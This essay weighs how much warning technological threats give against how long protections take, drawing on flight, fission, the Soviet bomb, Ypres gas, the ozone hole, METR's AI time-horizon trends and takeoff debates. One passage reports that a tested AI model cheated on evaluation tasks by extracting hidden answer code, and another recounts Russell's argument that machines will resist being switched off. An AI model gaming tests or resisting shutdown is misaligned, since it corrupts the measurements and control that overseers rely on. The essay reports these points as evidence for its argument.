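# Will a technological threat give warning before it arrives, and how early should preparation start?

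## Why prepare before a threat is in sight?

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, computers able to break today's encryption and highly capable AI systems can all do harm on a very large scale. Protections against them include vaccines, treaties, replacement equipment and safety standards, many of which take years to put in place. A society that waits for clear evidence of a danger before it starts preparing will be safe only if it still has enough time to finish.

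In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the AI version of this old problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so early action can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, however, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, progress will outrun normal policymaking, so governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as the evidence comes in.

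The reasoning behind that advice applies to any technology. An invented case brings out its parts.

### An eight-year protection and a five-year warning

Suppose fuel companies develop an engineered alga that grows fast in salt water. Once it is established in the open sea, it starves the fish and nobody can remove it. Treatment plants at every large port would protect against this by killing the alga in the ballast water that ships discharge. Governments need one year to decide and find the money, engineers need three to design and test the plants, and builders need four to construct them.

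| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2030 | A laboratory reports a strain that survives in cold seawater. A few marine biologists see what it could do. |
| 2032 | Last date on which an eight-year programme can start and still finish in time. |
| 2035 | Governments accept that large-scale farming is coming and that the alga will escape. |
| 2040 | The alga establishes itself in the open sea. |
| 2042 | Fish catches collapse. |
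| 2043 | The port plants open, if work began in 2035. |

*Arrival* is the moment after which the harm can no longer be prevented, which here is 2040, two years before anyone sees an empty net. A *signal* is a piece of evidence that a threat is approaching, whether or not anyone recognises it, such as the laboratory's result of 2030. *Warning time* runs from the moment decision-makers accept a sign as a warning until arrival. Governments accept one in 2035, so they have five years. They would have had none if they had accepted no sign as a warning until the catches collapsed. *Response time* is the time it takes to decide on, build and deploy an adequate protection, which here is eight years. *Lead time* runs from the start of preparation to arrival. If governments start preparing in 2035, their lead time is five years and they finish three years late. To finish by 2040, they have to start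 by 2032, three years before they accept any sign as a warning.

The laboratory published its evidence two years before the last safe date to start preparing, but institutions were late to accept it. Warning time therefore depends on how quickly institutions accept evidence, as well as on the technology.

Only part of the programme had to start early. If *R* is the response time, *W* the warning time and *E* the years of work already done when the warning comes, the protection is ready in time when *R* − *E* ≤ *W*. The early work therefore has to cover only the shortfall, *R* − *W*, which is three years here. If the engineers had designed and tested the plants beforehand, the remaining five years of funding and construction would have fitted exactly into the five years of warning. Design is the cheap part of this programme. Where construction is the slow step, doing three years of the work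 early costs much more.

Response time also depends on which protection a society chooses. If governments could ban the alga farms and enforce the ban within two years, a five-year warning would be ample. Whether a warning is long enough depends on the response time of the fastest adequate protection.

People who expect "some warning" can mean different things. The paper of 2030 shows that the threat is possible, the findings that governments accept in 2035 show that it is near, and the collapse of 2042 shows that it has begun to do harm. The collapse is the most convincing evidence, but it comes too late to use. A society can have decades of warning that a threat is possible and none that it is near. Harm can still be useful evidence when it is small. If the alga had choked one enclosed bay in 2031, that would have been a *warning shot*, a limited harmful event that shows a larger harm of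 the same kind is possible.

Chan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence that they want AI companies to report about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI-driven research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some data would help show how likely such an event is, such as how much shortages of computing power slow research. Other data would help show that one had started, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce.

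### The argument in premises

The case for starting before the warning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some adequate protections take years to put in place.
2. Warning time may be shorter than that.
3. Being unready would be very costly, or impossible to undo.
4. Something useful can be done now at an acceptable cost.
5. So some work should start before the warning.

Critics who reject the conclusion do so for different reasons, and it helps to know which premise a given critic denies.

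Chan and colleagues argue that some protections stay slow even when technology speeds up. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people must manufacture, ship and administer each vaccine dose. Chan and colleagues partly agree with the objection that protections will speed up too. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems, and AI could also accelerate safety research. The premise is most secure for physical protections such as vaccines.

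The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will deal with all serious risks from AI, according to *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (Russell, 2019). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answers that such a culture, when it works, consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. If so, Pinker is relying on early work and has not shown that it is unnecessary. His position still has some force if we assume that ordinary engineering, done while products are being built, can respond quickly enough.

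A technological threat may give little warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. He compared this to a driver who reacts so slowly that the car has already hit the wall. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to AI research stay where past data put them and no other bottleneck appears. At that pace, development that would once have given five years' warning would give six months.

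Both conditions could fail, and Chan and colleagues call the data limited. They also give reasons why society might have longer. AI systems could surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics well before they do so generally, and even generally superhuman systems would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. Someone convinced by these reasons would deny that the warning will be short, but might accept the rest of the argument. The record of earlier technologies is the obvious place to look for evidence on this premise, which is only that warning time *may* fall short, not that it will.

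**The danger of being unready.** The extreme case is an existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one where a bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Humankind learned to manage wild animals, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by trial and error, because they happened many times and humankind survived them. Bostrom argues that existential risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors", so he calls the reactive approach (see what happens, limit the damage, learn from experience) "unworkable". He asks instead for foresight about new types of threat, and for a willingness to take decisive preventive action and accept the moral and economic sacrifices it requires.

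Bostrom's point is close to a truism given the definition, which makes it hard to dispute but also limits what it shows. It rules out waiting until the full harm has begun, but not waiting for a warning that the threat is near. It also leaves open whether people could first learn from smaller accidents of the same kind.

Most threats are not existential, and for a disaster that society can recover from, the premise depends on ordinary losses. Russell's example is nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, several countries abandoned the technology or planned to, and between 1991 and 2010 the world added net capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl. Russell blames the accidents and does not try to separate them from other causes, such as the cost of building reactors, so the figure is suggestive at best. Still, a society that is unprepared for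 a disaster can lose the benefits of a technology as well as suffer the damage.

Some critics think there is little to prepare for. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning whom Russell quotes, says that AI systems will have no self-preservation instinct or similar drives unless people build them in. Russell replies that a machine will pursue its own survival as a step towards almost any objective, because it cannot achieve the objective if someone switches it off. This dispute is only about AI, so its outcome would not affect the case for preparing early for pandemics or threats to encryption.

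**Useful work now.** I take this to be where the more careful critics stand.

 

*Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an overview page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives two reasons to work on near-term risks first. People see distant risks poorly and so aim their efforts badly, and only people alive now can deal with present risks, while later generations can deal with later ones. Bengio and colleagues worry about entrenching measures that do not work. On these grounds, a critic can accept that protections are slow to put in place, warnings are short and disasters are terrible, and still say that nothing worth doing is available yet. According to Russell, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, also objected that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

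This objection is strong against detailed regulation for machines that nobody has built, but much weaker against measurement. Chan and colleagues first ask for visibility, through standard reports from AI companies to governments and auditors and funding for outside groups that can measure progress. Such work costs little compared with a halt to research, and it can provide earlier warning. The EA Forum page also lists capacity-building as a reason to begin early, since it may increase the total effort available later.

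### Why the threat need not be near

The most common objection to early preparation is that the danger is too far off. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about superintelligent AI (AI far beyond human abilities) to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell answers that when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take.

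All four premises can be true even if the threat is far off. For its distance to be an objection to preparing now, Ng would also have to claim that an adequate warning will come later or that nothing useful can be done in the meantime.

Russell's better-known example makes the same point with aliens. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recounts a talk he gave in November 2013 to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would reach Earth in thirty to fifty years. He writes that "pandemonium" would not begin to describe the reaction, whereas the reaction to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming. For a later talk he turned the scene into an email exchange in which humanity sends the aliens an out-of-office reply. In an early printed version in *The Independent*,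 Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) have the aliens due in "a few decades". Retellings sometimes give the date as thirty years instead of the range in Russell's own text.

The example is a good argument against ignoring a threat because it is thirty years away. It does not show that warnings can be short, because the aliens send theirs decades ahead and everybody believes it. AI, pathogens and most other technological threats come with no such message. Russell himself notes a more hopeful difference, which is that people have some say over AI and none over the aliens.

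So the argument holds for a threat that may be far away, or may never come. What it does require is a real chance that response time exceeds warning time. A rough test for a piece of early work makes this visible. The work is worth its cost *c* if

*c* < *p* × *g* × *s* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the threat ever arrives, *g* the chance that response time would then exceed warning time, *s* the chance that the early work closes the gap, and *L* the loss it would avert. Take the alga again, with invented figures. Let *p* be 10%, *g* 30% and *s* 50%, which multiply to 1.5%. If the collapse of the fisheries would cost $200 billion, the early design work is worth up to $3 billion, and a $50 million design programme is an easy choice. If the collapse would cost only $2 billion, the work is worth $30 million, and the same programme is a waste.

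The formula does not include an arrival date. The time until the threat arrives still matters indirectly, mainly through *s*, because engineers are more likely to design the wrong thing when the threat is far off.

The probabilities are judgements based on what is known at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk at the time, because people can decide only on what they know. By that standard, many imaginary dangers would also count as risks, so they have to be sorted by the size of the product on the right-hand side.

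The need to prepare before any warning does not by itself justify starting today. If planners knew that the threat could not arrive before 2090 and that the protection would take eight years, they could wait until 2082 to start and lose nothing. Uncertainty about either figure is enough to justify starting now, because the threat might come sooner than expected or the protection might take far longer than eight years.

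## How much warning did earlier technologies give?

Some earlier technologies gave very little warning, and at least one gave a lot. The people who built each technology, the governments it affected and the general public usually found out at different times, sometimes years apart, so a single warning time for each case would hide these differences.

### Powered flight, 1901–1908

In 1901, after a poor season of glider trials, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in 1908, by which time it was a joke at his own expense.

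On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. According to the magazine American Heritage, by October 1905 they had a practical aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, but the press and public still did not know of them. They then stopped flying until 1908. In December 1905 a visitor went to their home town of Dayton, Ohio, to check their claims, and met nobody who knew of them until he found the boy who had delivered his telegrams. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, *Scientific American* did not declare until May 1908 that there could be "no further doubt". *The Wrights*, a short history from The Henry Ford museum, attributes some of the disbelief to the brothers' secrecy, which kept copycats away.

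The Wright brothers had about a year's notice of powered flight, counting from the autumn of 1902, when they solved the problem of control with a new glider and turned to building a machine with an engine. Most people didn't learn of the first flight until more than four years after it happened.

The invention of flight is a weaker example of a danger that arrives without notice than its fame suggests, because flight harmed nobody in 1903. If the threat is bombing from the air, it began in 1911, when an Italian airman dropped small bombs in Libya, and anyone who believed the news of 1908 had three years to prepare. The case does show that the best-placed people can misjudge a date badly and that proof can take years to spread.

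### Nuclear fission, 1933–1945

People speculated about atomic weapons for decades before anyone knew how to make one. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects forty years of such speculation. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might lack only a detonator, and by 1914 H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs into a novel. There was plenty of warning that such a weapon might be possible, but warning that it was near came much later.

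| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1933 | Ernest Rutherford calls talk of using atomic energy "moonshine". Leó Szilárd thinks of the chain reaction. |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that neutrons split uranium. |
| Early 1939 | Enrico Fermi puts the chance of a chain reaction at "ten per cent". |
| 3 March 1939 | Szilárd and Walter Zinn detect the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. |
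| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team runs the first chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. |

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed as moonshine the claim that anyone could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal". He was right about that, although he often appears in lists of failed forecasts. Physicists at the time were firing protons at lithium, and so few hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*. Rutherford gave no date and did not rule out new means, which appeared within six years.

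Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost at once. If some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, each reaction would set off more, and the process would spread by itself. He filed a patent in 1934 (AI Impacts, *Examples of early action on risks*), then looked for a suitable element without success. In his reminiscences, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he describes writing to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. The letter is dated 21 December 1938. That same week, Hahn and Strassmann in Berlin sent off the paper with their evidence that uranium splits, which gave physicists a way to make a chain reaction.

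A few weeks after the news of fission reached America, Szilárd asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep quiet about the subject. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilárd and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission releases neutrons and that a chain reaction can then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

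Some retellings turn Fermi's "ten per cent" into 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The subtraction is fair, but Fermi's figure was an offhand estimate about something he was already investigating, not a firm denial. He had thought of the chain reaction independently and had raised it at a private meeting in Washington. The ten per cent also covered two steps, releasing neutrons and using them to make a chain reaction. Herbert Anderson, who worked with Fermi at Columbia, recalled in an account on the American Institute of Physics website that Fermi thought extra neutrons "quite likely" and immediately designed an experiment to look for them. If Anderson's and Szilárd's memories are both accurate, most of Fermi's doubt was about the second step. The ten per cent figure comes only from Szilárd, who was on the other side of the argument and told the story many years later.

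By the rough test in the previous section, a ten per cent chance of atomic bombs was already a strong reason to act. Fermi and Szilárd both saw the possibility but disagreed about what caution required. Fermi wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilárd wanted to assume it was real and take precautions.

Szilárd and his colleagues had good evidence that a chain reaction was possible from 3 March 1939, when his experiment with Zinn showed that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed. That was three years and nine months before the Chicago pile and almost six and a half years before Hiroshima. Even so, Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally expected that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation.

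The American government was slower to accept the evidence. Its uranium committee first met in October 1939 and promised $6,000 for graphite. According to Szilárd, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on whether a chain reaction was possible from June 1939 to April 1940. The committee's chairman then dissolved a panel of scientific advisers, some of whom were not American citizens, because he feared a congressional investigation if the money was wasted. Columbia received its $40,000 contract in November 1940, twenty months after the decisive experiment and four years and nine months before Hiroshima. The public could read about atomic bombs in 1939, but most people did not know that one was near until after Hiroshima was bombed.

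Szilárd was right about the physics, but his warning about Germany was a false alarm because Germany never built the bomb he feared.

### The Soviet bomb, 1946–1949

American intelligence analysts had an easier task than Fermi. They knew that an atomic bomb worked and who was trying to build the next one, and several had worked on the American project. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates made by the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates.

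| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) describes how an American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific a few days later. This triggered the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events had caused the previous 111, and scientists needed more flights and laboratory work to be sure that this one came from a bomb. On 19 September, State Department officials began drafting answers to questions they expected after President Truman announced the test. The next day, the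 CIA issued a memorandum that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman made his announcement on 23 September.

The analysts erred mainly by underestimating the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the country had little usable ore, and the analysts trusted the surveys over newer evidence. A source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States then produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts saw that this implied two large reactors, but concluded that the known ore could not supply them. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the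 West had no direct evidence of.

The analysts' estimates became more precise but less accurate as they studied the problem. The vague range from 1946 was off by only about four months, while the later "most probable date" was off by almost four years.

The American government had almost three years' warning of the Soviet bomb, but thought it had much longer. From October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb by about 1953. In July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its bomb fourteen months later. A defence planned for completion by the most probable date would have been nearly four years late, and one planned for the earliest date about ten months late. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the error was only a "few months", which is reasonable if one counts from the earliest date. The Soviet leadership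 had known since Stalin's decision in 1945 that it was trying to build a bomb. The American public heard about the bomb 25 days after the test.

### Poison gas at Ypres, 1915

The first large chlorine attack of the First World War is a cleaner test, because the protection was simple and we know how long it took to produce. Nicholson (2015), in *The Second Battle of Ypres*, dates the German orders to late January 1915. Troops had dug the cylinders into their trenches by mid-February, but the wind kept blowing the wrong way, so the army moved the operation to another part of the front. It had 5,730 cylinders in place there by 11 April and released the gas on 22 April.

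The Allies had several warnings during those twelve weeks. The French Tenth Army circulated a description of the cylinders on 30 March, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. *The Times* reported on 9 April that the Germans meant to use poisonous gas, and on 13 April a deserter told the French which stretch of the front would be attacked. General Ferry, who commanded the French division there, warned the British and Canadian units nearby and passed the report to his superiors, who doubted it. Cook finds in *Through Clouded Eyes* that Allied generals took no defensive measures because they had no idea what such an attack would be like. The high command dismissed the threat as a hoax or expected the gas to blow away like smoke.

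The generals had some reason for doubt. In October 1914 the Germans had fired tear gas shells at British troops, and the gas was so weak that the British learned of the attack only after the war. The historian Simon Jones explains that the Allies expected little from the new gas because earlier chemical weapons had done so little. The weak early attempts could have served as a warning, but they made the later threat look smaller.

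Ferry had nine days' warning. The high command, which would have had to order masks for the troops, accepted none of the signals, so its warning time was zero. Had it accepted the French report of 30 March, it would have had 23 days. Whether 23 days would have been enough depends on what protection counts as adequate.

| Protection | When British and Canadian troops had it | Time after the first attack |
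|---|---|---|
| Cloth soaked in urine | 24 April 1915 | 2 days |
| Cotton pads soaked in chemicals | 3 May 1915 | 11 days |
| Flannel hood with a visor | By 6 June 1915 | 45 days |
| Small box respirator, with a filter canister | From April 1916, standard by January 1917 | 1 year to 20 months |

Volunteers made the first 30,000 pads in 36 hours, but the troops did not receive them until 3 May, and by then the Germans had gassed the British twice more. In a test report quoted by The National Archives, the pads failed within five minutes, although the army's medical service wanted them to last at least twenty. The hood that Captain Cluny Macpherson designed was issued on 6 June, according to Legion Magazine. History Learning's *Gas masks in World War One* gives the dates for the box respirator.

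With 23 days' warning, then, the army could have given its men pads but probably not hoods. The pads might have taken less time to make because the pattern already existed. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* traces it to chemical factories and to naval ships, whose batteries could give off chlorine. The hood was harder to prepare in advance because Macpherson based his prototype on a captured German helmet. Even if the army had believed every report, its men would have faced the first attack in poor masks, though these would have been much better than nothing.

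### The ozone layer, 1974–1987

Damage to the ozone layer was accidental and gave much longer warning. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life on the surface from ultraviolet radiation.

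The press covered the story within months, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little beyond research and further talks. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

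Scientists therefore had thirteen years between the theory and the treaty, and newspaper readers had almost as long. The American government accepted the danger by 1978 at the latest, nine years before the treaty. But the theory predicted a slow thinning of the ozone layer over the whole globe, and official American estimates of the eventual loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Nobody predicted a hole over Antarctica, because the models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds in the polar stratosphere.

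Nobody had any warning of the ozone hole itself. By the time anyone noticed it, it was too late to prevent, and because CFCs remain in the air for fifty years or more, scientists expect it to close only in the 2060s.

The outcome was still good, largely because the damage grew with each year's emissions. In 1987 governments were too late to prevent the hole but early enough to prevent a much greater loss of ozone worldwide. They could also draw on Molina and Rowland's theory, which pointed to the cause, the Antarctic station's ozone measurements since the 1950s, and an existing convention to which they could attach a treaty. A threat that worsens gradually gives a society several chances to respond, unlike a gas cloud or an atomic bomb.

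### Why these cases give no frequency

Flight, fission, the Soviet bomb and the gas attack are famous partly because they surprised people, which is why writers use them to show that experts cannot see a technology coming. People who correctly said in 1850 that powered flight was at least fifty years away are rarely quoted.

Suppose history contains 200 dangerous technologies and ten of them gave too little warning. A list of the ten most famous surprises would consist of those ten. The list would be the same if the total were 20 or 2,000, so we can't use it to determine whether short warnings are common or rare.

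Memory also distorts the record in the other direction. If people noticed a danger early and dealt with it quietly, there may be no disaster for historians to write about, and long warnings will look rarer than they were. Histories that start with successful inventions also leave out warnings of things that never came, like the German atomic bomb. To estimate how often technologies gave long warnings, a researcher would have to choose the technologies without knowing how they turned out, then date each warning from documents written at the time. Counting how often technologies jump ahead of their trend is a step toward such an estimate, although a jump is not the same as a short warning.

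In all four surprises, people were hiding the work. The Wrights hid theirs from competitors, the Germans hid their gas cylinders from the Allies, and the American and Soviet governments hid their bomb projects. Secrecy probably shortens warnings, especially for the public, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the ozone hole also came as a surprise and nobody was hiding it.

How the cases were selected matters much less for the claim that a dangerous technology will always give enough warning, because one counterexample refutes it and Ypres is a good one. The chance that response time exceeds warning time, *g* in the previous section's rough test, must therefore be above zero. These cases do not settle whether *g* is 5% or 50%, and that difference could decide whether to start preparing at all for a loss that society can easily absorb.

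## Can steady progress or a forecast supply the warning?

Early preparation would be less urgent if steady progress or a forecast could supply the warning. People who measure a dangerous technology should see the danger coming if it improves steadily, and if experts can forecast when it will arrive, governments can count back from that date and start preparing in time.

### How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

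AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago, after rising by two units a year, and a new machine now manages 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump of at least a hundred years "large". They called it "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be an obvious break with it.

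To find jumps in progress, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty, then chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). Of the 38 trends it examined, twelve had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused these jumps, and Grace (2020) describes each in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

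| Event | What jumped | What outsiders could see beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Unknown |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | Years of construction beside the Thames |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Two failed attempts |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | The first cable, and a failed attempt in 1865 |
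| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | Very little |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | A newspaper prize and several teams preparing |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Years of construction |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | Early speculation, then secrecy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | Rising rocket speeds |
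| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | A related material the year before |

Five of the ten jumps came from large public projects that anyone could watch for months or years, so a jump on a chart is a poor guide to how much warning people had.

The researchers looked for trends with jumps, so a third is at best an upper bound on the share of all trends that have them. The trends averaged about one large, robust jump per thousand years of data. If that rate held for a hundred dangerous technologies, a government that has to worry about all of them would face such a jump about every ten years, even though jumps would be rare in any single technology.

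The 1919 flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none could cross the 1,600 miles of ocean, so their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. Once an aircraft had the range, the record rose to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record alone gave no warning of this jump, but anyone watching the range of aircraft had plenty. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile jump in the same way, from the trend in rocket speeds.

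A jump can also signal a change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is confirmed, people who have just been surprised by a technology should expect to have less time than before.

### Steady growth can still leave little time

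Progress without any jumps can be too fast as well. Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months, and decision-makers accept that it is dangerous when it has reached a fraction *f* of the dangerous level. Their warning time is then

*W* = *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

Going from 10% to 100% takes 3.3 doublings.

| Level at which people accept the sign | Warning if capability doubles every 4 months | Warning if it doubles every 7 months |
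|---|---|---|
| 50% of the dangerous level | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 23 months |
| 1% | 27 months | 47 months |
| 0.1% | 40 months | 70 months |

The same formula gives the capability level at which work on a slow protection must begin. If the protection takes five years and the capability doubles every seven months, work must begin when the capability is at 1/380 of the dangerous level, or at about 1/33,000 if it doubles every four months. At that stage the technology would look harmless to almost everybody, so it would be hard to justify a large programme by pointing to the curve.

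The two doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that pace, the step from 10% to 100% takes less than ten months.

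These figures are for software and research tasks, and the newest ones are unreliable because the best models have reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. The longest tasks in the original set took people 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above that length could not be trusted.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the cheating. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

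METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and also warned that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

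Two commentators draw opposite conclusions from recent evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on real work with AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relies on a November METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

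Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only four months at one company, and the public version of METR's study has important parts blacked out, so neither is conclusive. But they do show that planners can't rely on a doubling time staying constant. If a capability is 13 months from the dangerous level at the current pace and the pace doubles, fewer than seven months remain.

Even a perfectly steady trend would not give a date, because nobody knows what horizon is dangerous. Suppose the danger begins somewhere between tasks that take a person a working week (40 hours) and tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). That fifty-fold range is 5.6 doublings, so the possible dates span 23 months at the faster pace and 40 months at the slower one. Faster growth shortens the warning, but it also makes the date depend less on where the threshold lies.

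### Gradual and sudden takeoff

AI researchers have argued about "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a slow one lasting decades or more. He thought a slow takeoff was unlikely. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that takeoff was likely to be gradual, meaning that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

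*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI. An AI system might repeatedly improve its own design, or general intelligence might have a critical threshold, so that a machine becomes far more powerful once its last component is in place. Supporters of the threshold idea point to humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in ability. The 1919 flight is a better-documented example of a threshold. But the AI gains that people have measured over long periods were mostly smooth. AI Impacts found that the ratings of chess programs rose so evenly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

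The dispute matters less for warning time than it may seem. If takeoff lasted only days, nobody would have time to build anything, so every protection would have to be ready before it began. A gradual takeoff of Christiano's kind would bring several years of extraordinary growth, about 19% a year, which no government could overlook. But economic growth may be a late sign, because AI could become dangerous in a laboratory before it has doubled anyone's output. Four years is also too short for a protection that takes eight years to build. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes sudden takeoff from takeoff that is fast but continuous, and the doubling table shows why a continuous takeoff can still leave only months.

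### A correct forecast that never becomes a warning

Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. On average this takes twenty rolls. After thirty rolls without a one, the expected wait is still twenty rolls, and it is still twenty just before the roll that ends the game.

Suppose we roll a twenty-sided die once a year, and the threat arrives when we roll a one. The *hazard rate*, the chance that the threat arrives in the next year given that it has not arrived yet, is a constant 5%. A perfect forecaster would predict an average wait of twenty years every year, including the last year before the threat arrived. A government waiting for her forecast to shorten would get no warning, even though she had made no mistake.

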